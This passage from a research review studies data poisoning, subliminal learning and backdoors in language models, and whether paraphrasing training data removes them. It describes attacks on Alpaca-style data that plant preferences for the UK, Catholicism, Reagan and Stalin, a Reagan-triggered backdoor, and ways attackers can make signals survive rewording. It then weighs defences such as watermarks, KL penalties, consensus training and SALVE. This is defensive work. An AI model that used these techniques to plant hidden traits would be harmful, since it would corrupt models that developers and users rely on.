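A faithful paraphrase also has to keep the content of the teacher's answers. When asked for two examples of a liquid, the pro-UK teacher answered "Tea. Rain." The pro-Catholic teacher recommended the film *Silence*, which is about Jesuit missionaries, and the pro-Stalin teacher made up the password "Vostok77". All three answers are acceptable and got past the first filters. A later filter, a model with knowledge of the target and how the attack worked, caught them. But a rewriter that isn't looking for an attack has no reason to replace tea with another liquid.

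Paraphrasing can remove the part of the signal that is in the wording. In a list of things people forget when planning a party, for example, the rewriter changed "Bin liners" to "Trash bags". Yet paraphrasing weakened the preference for the United Kingdom least, even though that preference could show in British vocabulary and spelling. Across the four students, paraphrasing cut naming of the United Kingdom by 11%, compared with 36% for Catholicism, 39% for Reagan and 55% for Stalin. *Subliminal learning across models* (2025), a blog post by the same team on an earlier version of the attack, describes the pro-Stalin data as obsessed with "forging ahead". A rewriter may well tone down a stock phrase like that but keep a British reference such as tea. With only four runs for each target, some of this ranking could be chance.

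Gisler and colleagues object that associations with the target persisted in that earlier version despite the filtering. The team had conceded this in the post, saying the attack "isn't strictly subliminal". A reader's quick test in the comments supports the objection. The reader gave Claude Opus 4.5 a description of the method and the first 1,000 examples of each dataset, with the most overt ones removed. The model identified three of the five targets, including New York City and Stalin, but missed Catholicism and Reagan. When the team asked it about the three identified datasets without explaining the method, it recognised only the one about Stalin.

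As the objection says, the experiment doesn't show that wording alone can carry a preference from one model family to another. Gisler and colleagues controlled the content much more strictly, but they used the same model as teacher and student, and they say transfer between models remains untested under those controls.

But the objection makes matters worse for a defender who relies on paraphrasing, because a better paraphraser will also preserve a slight bias in what the answers mention.

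A few revealing answers can't account for most of the effect. The filter given the target removed between 1.4% and 5.8% of each dataset, and the students' average fell only from 56% to 48%. The researchers also trained a classifier on real poisoned examples and kept only the data it labelled clean. GPT-4.1 mini still named Reagan 56% of the time, the United Kingdom 36% and Catholicism 34%. Only the preference for Stalin disappeared, and the pro-Stalin answers were the ones the classifier detected best.

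In *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (2026), a follow-up post, Draganov and colleagues infer that the poison is not confined to the revealing answers or to phrasing, and say they don't know what it is. But they seem to have deleted the revealing answers and reworded the text only in separate tests, so either the teacher's wording or the revealing answers always remained. If the two reductions added up, doing both would lower the average to about 28%. A much lower figure would suggest that each channel had been making up for the loss of the other. A figure near 28% would mean that most of the remaining effect comes from something else, presumably choices of content too slight for a filter to notice.

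### Open questions and the poisoned share

The researchers scored the Alpaca questions by how many different good answers each one allows, so a request for a story scores high and a sum scores low. They then trained Gemma-3 on 5,000 pro-Catholic answers to the most open questions, and it named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 answers to questions in the middle of the scale, the rate stayed below 20%.

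We would expect this if the signal lies in the choice of content. Only one city is the capital of Spain, so naming it can't reveal what the teacher likes, but a teacher writing a story makes dozens of free choices. However, open questions also allow more freedom in wording, so we can't tell from this result whether the signal lies in the content or the wording.

The preference also seems to depend on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had as much effect as training on 4,000 and 6,000. This is weak evidence on its own, because the follow-up post also reports that a half-clean dataset had no effect, so the two datasets with 60% clean answers may have matched only because both failed. Comparing the half-clean dataset with the fully poisoned one gives better evidence. Going by the sizes used, both may have contained 5,000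 poisoned answers, in which case adding clean ones was enough to eliminate the effect.

Souly and colleagues found the opposite, that a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to implant a backdoor, regardless of dataset size. A comment on the follow-up post offers a good explanation. Their attack used a rare trigger that never appears in the clean documents, so nothing in those documents contradicts the backdoor. A general preference has no trigger, so every clean answer counteracts it.

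Suppose a neutral teacher answers "tea" to 10% of requests for a drink, and a teacher with a preference for the United Kingdom does so for 20%. If 40% of the training answers come from the second teacher, a student that learns the data well will answer "tea" about 14% of the time (0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10%). If that 40% share stays fixed, the figure is the same for 5,000 training answers as for 10,000.

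The effect was much stronger when the other half of the dataset contained the teacher's answers to closed questions instead of clean answers. The team thinks even those answers contain some poison. A reply to the comment about rare triggers suggests that they may be inert, and that the effect is stronger because, unlike the clean answers, they don't counteract the preference. Replacing them with a neutral teacher's answers to the same closed questions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

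In the main runs, including the paraphrase test, every training answer was poisoned. That fits an attacker who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset, or who has tampered with the model a company uses to write one, but not someone who plants pages on the web and controls perhaps a thousandth of the training text. If the effect depends on the share of text that is poisoned, the web attacker would achieve very little with this method, whether or not the text is paraphrased. Nobody has tested paraphrasing at a low share, where the preference is already weak and losing another third of it might matter more.

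### Associations that models share

Subliminal learning through numbers mostly requires the teacher and student to be the same model, so the transfer between model families needs another explanation. *Phantom Transfer* suggests that models learn common associations in pre-training that link subtle patterns of wording and framing to the target. For example, tea is associated with Britain in the text that every developer trains on. A student that learns to mention tea slightly more often may also adjust whatever it associates with tea, including a liking for Britain.

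According to a comment on the 2025 post, any model can learn the link between tweed and the United Kingdom because it exists in the world, whereas a link between owls and certain numbers may exist only inside one model.

Experiments with number lists fit this account. Feng and colleagues trained two students, a Qwen model and a Llama model, on the same million number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in only a few per cent. A million examples are far more than the roughly 50,000 in Alpaca, so a lack of data doesn't explain why number lists transfer the preference so poorly between model families.

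The students' mistakes also suggest that the data passes on a preference through its meaning. In the 2025 experiments, students trained on pro-Stalin data often preferred Lenin, and students trained on pro-Catholic data favored Eastern Orthodoxy after stricter filtering. The data seems to convey a group of related ideas more than one name. Paraphrasing may make the preference slightly less specific. For GPT-4.1 mini, it cut naming of the exact target by 46% and the broader score, which also accepts closely related answers, by 39%.

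Some results fit less well. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on an equal mix of answers from both teachers, it named Reagan 22% of the time, compared with 76% after training on Gemma-3's answers alone and 42% on GPT-4.1's alone. If both teachers expressed the preference through the same associations, the mix should give a rate between those two. This is weak evidence that some of the signal is specific to each teacher, because the mixed dataset may have been smaller and these are again single runs.

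The researchers also tried to produce the effect by giving the teacher a steering vector for the preference instead of an instruction. The resulting text was often blatant. When asked why someone might visit a zoo, the teacher mentioned "the intricate beauty of God's creation". Yet students trained on this text without filtering named the target or a close relative in at most 26% of their answers. The team calls this result confusing. If the students were learning from associations, open references to God should have worked better than mentions of tea and rain. Perhaps a student learns to copy blatant remarks as a matter of style, without any change in its preferences.

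Blank and colleagues transmitted preferences with steering vectors, but their teacher and student were the same model, so the failure here doesn't contradict their result. It does suggest that their explanation would need changes to cover transfer between model families.

The choice of target also matters a great deal. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini wrote answers that favoured each of 30 public figures in turn. The largest student, Gemma-3-27B, became at least ten percentage points more likely to name the favoured person for only 11 of the 30. The rise was 54 points for Neil Armstrong and zero for Pablo Picasso and George Orwell. These questions were harder because "Who is your favorite person?" allows far more answers than a question about presidents. Still, the paraphrase test covered only four targets, all of which work fairly well. Nobody knows whether paraphrasing would preserve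 the same share of a weak preference.

### Choosing answers instead of writing them

An attacker may be able to plant a trait without having a biased teacher write any of the training text. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) planted traits by choosing which examples to keep from an ordinary dataset. They used preference data, in which each question p comes with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. Training on this data makes a model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones.

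They describe the trait they want with an instruction s, such as "You really love owls", and measure how much that instruction would favour the preferred answer over the rejected one:

Δ = [log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁺ | p)] − [log P(r⁻ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Here P is the probability a language model assigns to an answer. Suppose the owl instruction raises the log-probability of a preferred answer about tax returns by 0.3 and lowers the rejected answer's by 0.1. The pair's score is 0.4, although neither answer has anything to do with owls. The method scores every pair, keeps the highest-scoring fraction and trains a student model on those pairs without the instruction.

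The theory behind it assumes that log-probabilities have a simple structure. Each question and answer corresponds to a vector ψ(p, r), each instruction to a vector φ(s), and the log-probability is approximately their dot product:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

Vectors of about 10,000 dimensions capture much of the structure in real models. Writing φ(∅) for the case with no instruction, the score becomes:

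Δ ≈ [ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)] · [φ(s) − φ(∅)]

The first bracket is the direction in which one training pair pushes the student, and the second is the direction of the trait. Most pairs push slightly towards the trait or slightly away from it, for no reason a reader could see. These pushes largely cancel in the full dataset, but in the selected subset they nearly all point the same way, so their sum can be large.

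Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture of the same title by one of the researchers describe three kinds of trait: liking an animal, answering in a foreign language even though all the selected examples are in English, and adopting a harmful persona. The researchers removed examples that related directly to the trait. The selected subsets also affected students from other model families, which the theory explains by assuming that different models have roughly the same ψ. This assumption is a mathematical version of the shared associations in *Phantom Transfer*. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used the same selection method to make models sycophantic or misaligned, and the effects again passed to different students.

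Neither the researchers' presentation nor the lecture notes describe a paraphrase test, so whether these selected subsets keep their effect after rewording is an open question. According to the theory, the result depends on how much of each pair's push towards the trait comes from what the answers say (c) and how much comes from how they say it (w). Over N pairs, the total push is N(c̄ + w̄), where the bars denote averages. A faithful rewriter with no bias of its own replaces the wording, so w̄ falls to about zero and N·c̄ remains. If the content supplied two-thirds of the push, paraphrasing would remove the other third.

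That happens to be close to the average reduction in *Phantom Transfer*, but the match shouldn't be taken as a measurement, because the rate at which a student names its favourite isn't proportional to the push and GPT-5.1-mini left some of the original wording unchanged. The selected preference data could also behave quite differently, because the method picks pairs by their total score and might rely mainly on wording.

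A preference introduced by selecting which examples to include would be harder to trace than one introduced by a biased teacher model. Every example could come from an unbiased source, so a record of which model wrote each text would not reveal the problem.

### A politician as the trigger

*Phantom Transfer* also includes a backdoor in which references to Ronald Reagan make the model favour Catholicism. Gemma-3 reworded the questions under an instruction to love Reagan, then answered them under a separate instruction to love Catholicism. The researchers filtered out references to both and mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. Because the training data never names Reagan, a student model has to learn the link between him and the faint leaning in the questions.

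All four students named Catholicism more often when the prompt mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned jazz or robotics. A mention of the United States had a smaller effect in the same direction. The backdoor worked even though half of the data was clean, which fits the idea that clean examples do less to weaken behaviour tied to a trigger. The reverse arrangement, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite, worked much worse, and the researchers don't explain why. Questioning the finished models sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but less often when they had a backdoor.

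The follow-up post reports that paraphrasing had little effect on this backdoor either. However, the paraphrase defence rewords only answers, and the trigger was in the questions, which apparently went into training exactly as Gemma-3 had written them. The experiment therefore shows that the payload, a liking for Catholicism spread over thousands of answers, can survive rewording, but it didn't test whether the trigger can. Many of the questions had been shortened to a few words, such as "Define API", so rewording them again would also have changed little.

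## What changes when the attacker expects the rewriting

Many of the attacks in the earlier experiments were not designed to get past a rewriter, because they existed before anyone tried rewording against them. Graf and colleagues took their four attacks from Zhang and colleagues, and Halloran and Bhatt took their poisoned data from BackdoorLLM. An adaptive attacker knows which defence the developer uses and plans for it. Developers should assume that attackers can find out which defence they use because, as Graf and colleagues point out, teams that publish their training data also publish the tools they used to prepare it.

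An ordinary test reports how well one attack, chosen in advance, works after rewording. If s(a, R) is the success rate of attack a after rewriter R has reworded the training data, an adaptive attacker achieves:

max s(a, R), over all attacks a that the attacker can afford and that serve the same goal

The condition about the goal matters because the goal limits which signals an attacker can use. Someone who wants a hidden switch can't use a claim about aircraft instead, however well such claims survive rewording. But they can choose from many kinds of trigger for the switch. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, paraphrasing removed every rare-word trigger but almost none of the topic triggers, with the same payload for both. A test that used only rare words would have made paraphrasing look like a nearly perfect defence.

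Mateos Salles and colleagues came close to an adaptive test when they chose names that their rewriters usually kept. The attack worked far more often with these names than with tokens chosen without regard to the rewriter, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

*TRIS* (2026) tests a three-layer defence against a related attack, the poisoning of documents that a model looks up while answering a question. One layer searches for repeated trigger wording. When the triggers were exact, attacks still succeeded 3.0% of the time on one set of questions. Paraphrasing the triggers got the poison past that layer with almost no drawback for the attacker. Another layer, which depends less on exact wording, left a success rate of 32.0% on its own. The third layer wasn't running in that test, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The paper also describes stronger attackers, up to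 one with full access to the defence, but tests only an attacker who knows its general design.

### What lasts, and what it costs the attacker

A signal that is part of the text's meaning tends to survive paraphrasing, as the tests with topics and brand claims showed. The drawback for the attacker is that a filter can also detect it. Yan and colleagues' ChatGPT filter caught nearly all the hostile answers about Joe Biden, though it missed more of the flattering ones.

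Repeating the signal in independent forms should also help it last. If it appears in k forms, and each survives rewording with probability s, the chance that at least one survives is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With eight forms that each have a 30% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 94%. This figure is calculated, not tested, and it overstates the attacker's chances because one rewriter tends to make the same kind of edit everywhere. The forms also have to differ in content, since Wu and colleagues found that paraphrases of a few texts couldn't replace a variety of texts. Repetition therefore requires more material, and it makes the repeated element easier to find by counting, which is the first step in Wang and colleagues' defence.

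A signal that matches the rewriter's own style should also survive, though this too is untested. Rewriting clean text gives it the same style, which dilutes the signal, so the attacker depends on the developer leaving much of the data unrewritten. Such a trigger is also hard to control, as the stray advertisements in Wei and colleagues' experiment showed.

Signals spread thinly over many examples are the hardest to find, but they probably can't carry much detail. The classifier in *Phantom Transfer* correctly identified which of five datasets an example came from 40% of the time. If its mistakes fell evenly on the other four, it extracted about 0.15 bits from each example. Telling five datasets apart takes only 2.3 bits in total, and thousands of examples just repeat that information. A string of eight random letters contains about 38 bits, and a student that learns average tendencies has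 no obvious way to assemble one.

The evidence mostly fits this argument. Preferences for animals and politicians spread this way, and in Blank and colleagues' tests, only preferences that a single steering vector could produce spread. Backdoors have also passed from teacher to student, but the one in *Phantom Transfer* linked two broad tendencies, a reference to Ronald Reagan and a liking for Catholicism. Nobody has shown a diffuse signal that teaches a precise command and survives paraphrasing.

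### A trial with feedback from the filters

Graf and colleagues ran one adaptive trial, in which GPT-4.1 repeatedly revised poisoned comments. The revisions did not significantly raise the comments' survival. Some of the comments stated false facts, some made damaging claims about public figures, and others misstated which company had made a model.

This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a comment is a small part of a page. The page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic, so better wording could not have helped the comment. If a page falls far short of its threshold, one comment probably can't raise its score enough to pass.

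This trial didn't involve rewriting, so its result may not carry over. Graf and colleagues' rewriter handled at most 225 words at a time, so a comment's own wording would have much more influence on whether it survives. But the more that already survives, the less an attacker can gain by adapting. Most of their brand claims survived without any adaptation, so better wording could add little. Adapting a trigger string could in principle help far more, but the string would have to become content that the rewriter tends to preserve, which a filter could then detect.

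### Marks that data owners design to last

Data owners who watermark their text face a harmless version of the attacker's problem. They add a pattern to the text so that they can later show a model was trained on it, but a trainer who wants to hide this may reword the text first.

*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how rewording affects such marks. A teacher model wrote 200,000 watermarked questions and answers, and a 7-billion-parameter student trained on them. The two watermarks, KGW and Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, slightly favour certain tokens. In the simplest version the favoured tokens are always the same, and in the others they depend on the previous one or two tokens.

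The table gives p-values for the student's output. A p-value is the probability of finding a pattern at least this strong if there were no mark. For the last column, the researchers estimated the mark from how training on the marked text had changed a model, then steered the paraphraser away from the favoured tokens.

| Watermark | Tokens examined | No rewording | Ordinary paraphrase | Paraphrase aimed at the mark |
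|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, fixed tokens | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 |
| KGW, one token before | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 |
| KGW, two tokens before | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| SynthID-Text, fixed tokens | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| SynthID-Text, one token before | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.02 | 0.45 |

Ordinary paraphrasing removed the weaker marks but left the two strongest clearly detectable. The fixed KGW mark fell from about 19 standard errors to 4.3, a loss of roughly three-quarters. These marks are pure surface signals, but they can survive because a real paraphraser keeps some of the original words, and the remaining bias becomes easier to detect as output grows. Paraphrasing aimed at the mark removed it in every case, so the advantage here went to the side that knew what the other had done.

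These results probably overstate how well an equally strong attack would survive, because an owner only needs a statistical test to detect the mark in thousands of tokens, while an attacker has to change how the model behaves.

A mark can also be part of the text's meaning. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented a dish called Heritage Pie, which comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. They trained small models on 100 million tokens that included documents about it. With 256 documents, less than 0.1% of the data, the models assigned significantly higher probability to the invented facts than to similar facts with other countries and ingredients. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 such documents, the mark survived fine-tuning on trivia questions. When asked about the pie after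 that fine-tuning, the model gave the right details 76.5% of the time on average.

Cui and colleagues varied the wording of their documents themselves, but didn't test a trainer who rewords them. Identical copies left the strongest mark. Paraphrases, independently written documents and documents in different styles left weaker ones, but most of the difference disappeared as the number of documents grew. A faithful rewriter would therefore probably weaken such a mark without removing it. Filters that look for repetition or odd wording caught repeated passages and random strings but missed the invented facts. The mark weakened when the training data grew from 100 million to a billion tokens, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

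Other owners have tried more diffuse marks. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, 2026) made small edits that kept the meaning but put randomly chosen pairs of words together more often. They could detect the mark in a model's output even when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (*Asking Back*, 2026) had a teacher model end its answers with a follow-up question, and its student models picked up the habit. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts, the share of the habit that students kept was 21% to 112% of the share the teacher kept. They left rewording the answers, which contain the mark, to future work.

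### Defences that do not depend on wording

An attacker who expects a rewriter can change the signal to get past it, so a developer might do better to restrict who can supply the text. Graf and colleagues suggest removing readers' comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages that let anyone post, and comparing copies of a page over time to find newly added text. They didn't test these measures, none of which depends on how a claim is worded. The measures only help with text that strangers add to web pages.

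In Halloran and Bhatt's tests, safety rewriting with retrieved examples worked better than plain paraphrasing. But the method relies on the rewriter replacing harmful content, so it may not remove a preference spread over ordinary answers. Other researchers have therefore changed the training process instead.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, limit how far a student can move from the original model early in training. They add a penalty to the usual training loss:

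loss = task loss + λ(t) × KL(original ‖ student)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The weight λ(t) is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The student therefore has to stay close to the original model at first but can learn the task later.

They tested this on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Teachers instructed to love an animal wrote step-by-step solutions to math problems, and students based on the same model trained on them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the students' probability of naming the animal rose and how much their math accuracy improved.

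| Students | Trait gain, ordinary training | Trait gain, with penalty | Maths gain, ordinary training | Maths gain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.32 | 4.14 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| Average of the other four | 0.82 | 0.03 | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| Average of all five | 3.32 | 0.85 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

Most of the average reduction comes from Gemma, because the other four models barely acquired the trait. The loss of improvement in mathematics also varied by model, and Llama lost 7.3 points. In a second experiment, a teacher solved the problems in French. Students trained without the penalty then answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time. The rate was 5.5% for students trained with the penalty, the same as before training, and 39.1% when the researchers applied the penalty only at the end of training.

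Yanagisawa and colleagues also found that paraphrasing didn't reliably stop the animal preferences, but they reworded only the standard instructions that accompanied each problem, not the teacher's solutions. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when all the training text is rewritten. They also couldn't reliably produce misaligned students, so nobody knows whether the penalty prevents more dangerous traits. The penalty might do little against a backdoor with many poisoned examples, because the student can learn the backdoor later in training, just as it learns the mathematics.

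### Agreement between sources

A developer who buys data from several suppliers can compare what each dataset teaches. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer trains a separate copy of the same original model on each supplier's data. These models then jointly write new answers to all the training questions, and a new student model trains on them. Unlike paraphrasing, this process can remove a claim or an opinion.

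The models choose each token together. Let πᵢ(v) be the probability that model i gives to token v. The simpler of the two main rules gives each token a score equal to the lowest probability that any model assigns it:

score(v) = minᵢ πᵢ(v)

The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. The second rule compares each model's token probabilities with the original model's. If every model raised a token's probability, or every model lowered it, the rule applies the smallest change. Otherwise it keeps the original probability.

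Suppose the original model begins an answer with "Eagle:" 1% of the time. One supplier's data raises this to 90%, and the other's leaves it at 1%. Averaging the two models gives 45.5%. The minimum rule gives about 9%, because the two models also overlap very little on other openings, so rescaling raises the 1% minimum. The second rule gives 1%.

In the experiment behind this example, both datasets taught the model to end with a joke, and each also taught its own unwanted opening. The student trained under the minimum rule kept the joke's label in 94.1% of answers and used neither opening in any of 320 answers. In another test, the datasets hid animal preferences in number lists. A student trained under the second rule kept the label 86.2% of the time, and its preference for the two animals rose by only 0.55 points in total.

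A third experiment combined a language task with bad medical advice. All four models learned the task, and up to three of them also learned to give bad advice. Under the second rule, students still gave bad advice in only 2.5% to 5.0% of answers, and their accuracy on the task was 86% to 88%, up from 65.8% for the original model. But the models that learned to give bad advice differed only in their random seeds, so the experiment provides little evidence about data from independent suppliers.

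Requiring every model to agree can discard something useful if one supplier left it out. When one of four datasets contained no jokes, the minimum rule removed them. Accepting agreement among three models restored the joke's label in 104 of 128 answers. But in the medical experiment, the same looser rule let bad advice into 1 of 80 answers when one model had learned it, 13 when two had, and 36 when three had.

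The method assumes that the developer knows which supplier provided each example, and that more suppliers teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. An attacker could break the second assumption by posing as several suppliers. Narang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody has tested the method against suppliers who adapt their data to the rule. The method also suits web text poorly, because web text doesn't come from a few known suppliers.

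*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* uses agreement in the opposite way. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, consider several datasets on different tasks, all written by one teacher. A trait of the teacher should change a student's weights in much the same way whatever the task, while useful skills vary from task to task. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on each dataset and estimate the direction of the trait in the weights:

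û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and S measures how the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the average change along directions where the datasets disagree. The developer can amplify the result to find out what the trait is, or remove it from the student. Egan and colleagues report that the method recovered animal preferences without labels and suppressed them with almost no effect on the tasks. But the calculation always produces some direction, so a developer has to check whether it represents a trait.

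The two methods could give opposite results if one biased rewriter reworded every supplier's data. All the models would then learn the rewriter's bias, and Narang and colleagues' rules would keep it because the suppliers agree on it. Egan and colleagues' method would look for this kind of shared change. This is another reason to record which model reworded each dataset.

### Turning a dataset into a readable instruction

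Hu and colleagues, who used preference data to make models sycophantic, also developed a way to describe a hidden trait in words. If an instruction such as "You love cats" shaped a teacher's answers, giving the original model the same instruction should make those answers easier to predict. They prove that, under idealised conditions, no other instruction makes the data as easy to predict.

Searching through all possible instructions is impractical, so the SALVE method first uses training to find a set of numerical inputs that works like an instruction. It then asks the model to put these inputs into words, and builds the description one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

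On number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, SALVE named the animal in 18 of the 20 instructions it recovered. Seven methods that search for text in other ways never named it, while an earlier method that, like SALVE, asks the model to put its inputs into words succeeded 17 times. SALVE's instructions improved prediction about three-quarters as much as the teacher's real instruction did. The method worked even on datasets that didn't change the student's preferences. With the selected preference data, it recovered a description of the sycophancy or misalignment for most of the students, including models unrelated to the one that had selected the data. With randomly selected data, it almost always produced generic instructions.

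The descriptions can include invented details. For example, one recovered instruction about flattering people also mentioned carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues mainly studied datasets that had a real instruction behind them. A single description may also cover only the strongest trait in a dataset.

SALVE could help measure what rewording removes from a distributed signal, which the text survival rate can't do. A defender could run SALVE before and after rewording and check whether a specific description turns into a generic one. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a generic description wouldn't prove that the data was clean.

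### A sound test of rewording

A sound test needs a clean dataset that has gone through the same rewriter as the poisoned one, because rewording changes text in ways unrelated to poison. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) found that a classifier that only counted words could easily distinguish originals from rephrased versions in four of five datasets, but could barely distinguish two rephrased versions from the same model. Training can also shift a model's preferences even when the data has no bias. Yanagisawa and colleagues saw this in their clean runs, especially for animals that a model already named often.

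The test should also measure the behaviour with and without the trigger. The table shows invented figures for the share of harmful requests answered by models trained on reworded data.

| Training data | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 9% |
| Poisoned, case A | 35% | 41% |
| Poisoned, case B | 5% | 41% |

Both poisoned models have an attack success rate of 41%. The effect of the backdoor itself is the extra rise that the trigger causes in the poisoned model:

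backdoor effect = (poisoned with trigger − poisoned without) − (clean with trigger − clean without)

This is 1 point in case A and 31 points in case B. In case A, rewriting has disabled the trigger, but the model now answers more harmful requests in general. In case B, the backdoor still works. The defender would need a different remedy in each case.

The test should use several rewriters, because rewriters differed widely in Mateos Salles and colleagues' experiments. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) offers an example from watermark detection, using three paraphrasing models and up to nine rounds of rewording. A test of training data should also report what the student learned from the useful part of the data, since a rewriter that deleted everything would remove every backdoor.

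The test requires 24 training runs, three for each combination of data (clean or poisoned) and text version (the original or the output of one of three rewriters). These would take about two and a half hours at the speed Halloran and Bhatt report for their largest model. The attacker should then be allowed to choose a new attack after seeing the results, which would add only 12 runs because the clean runs can be reused.
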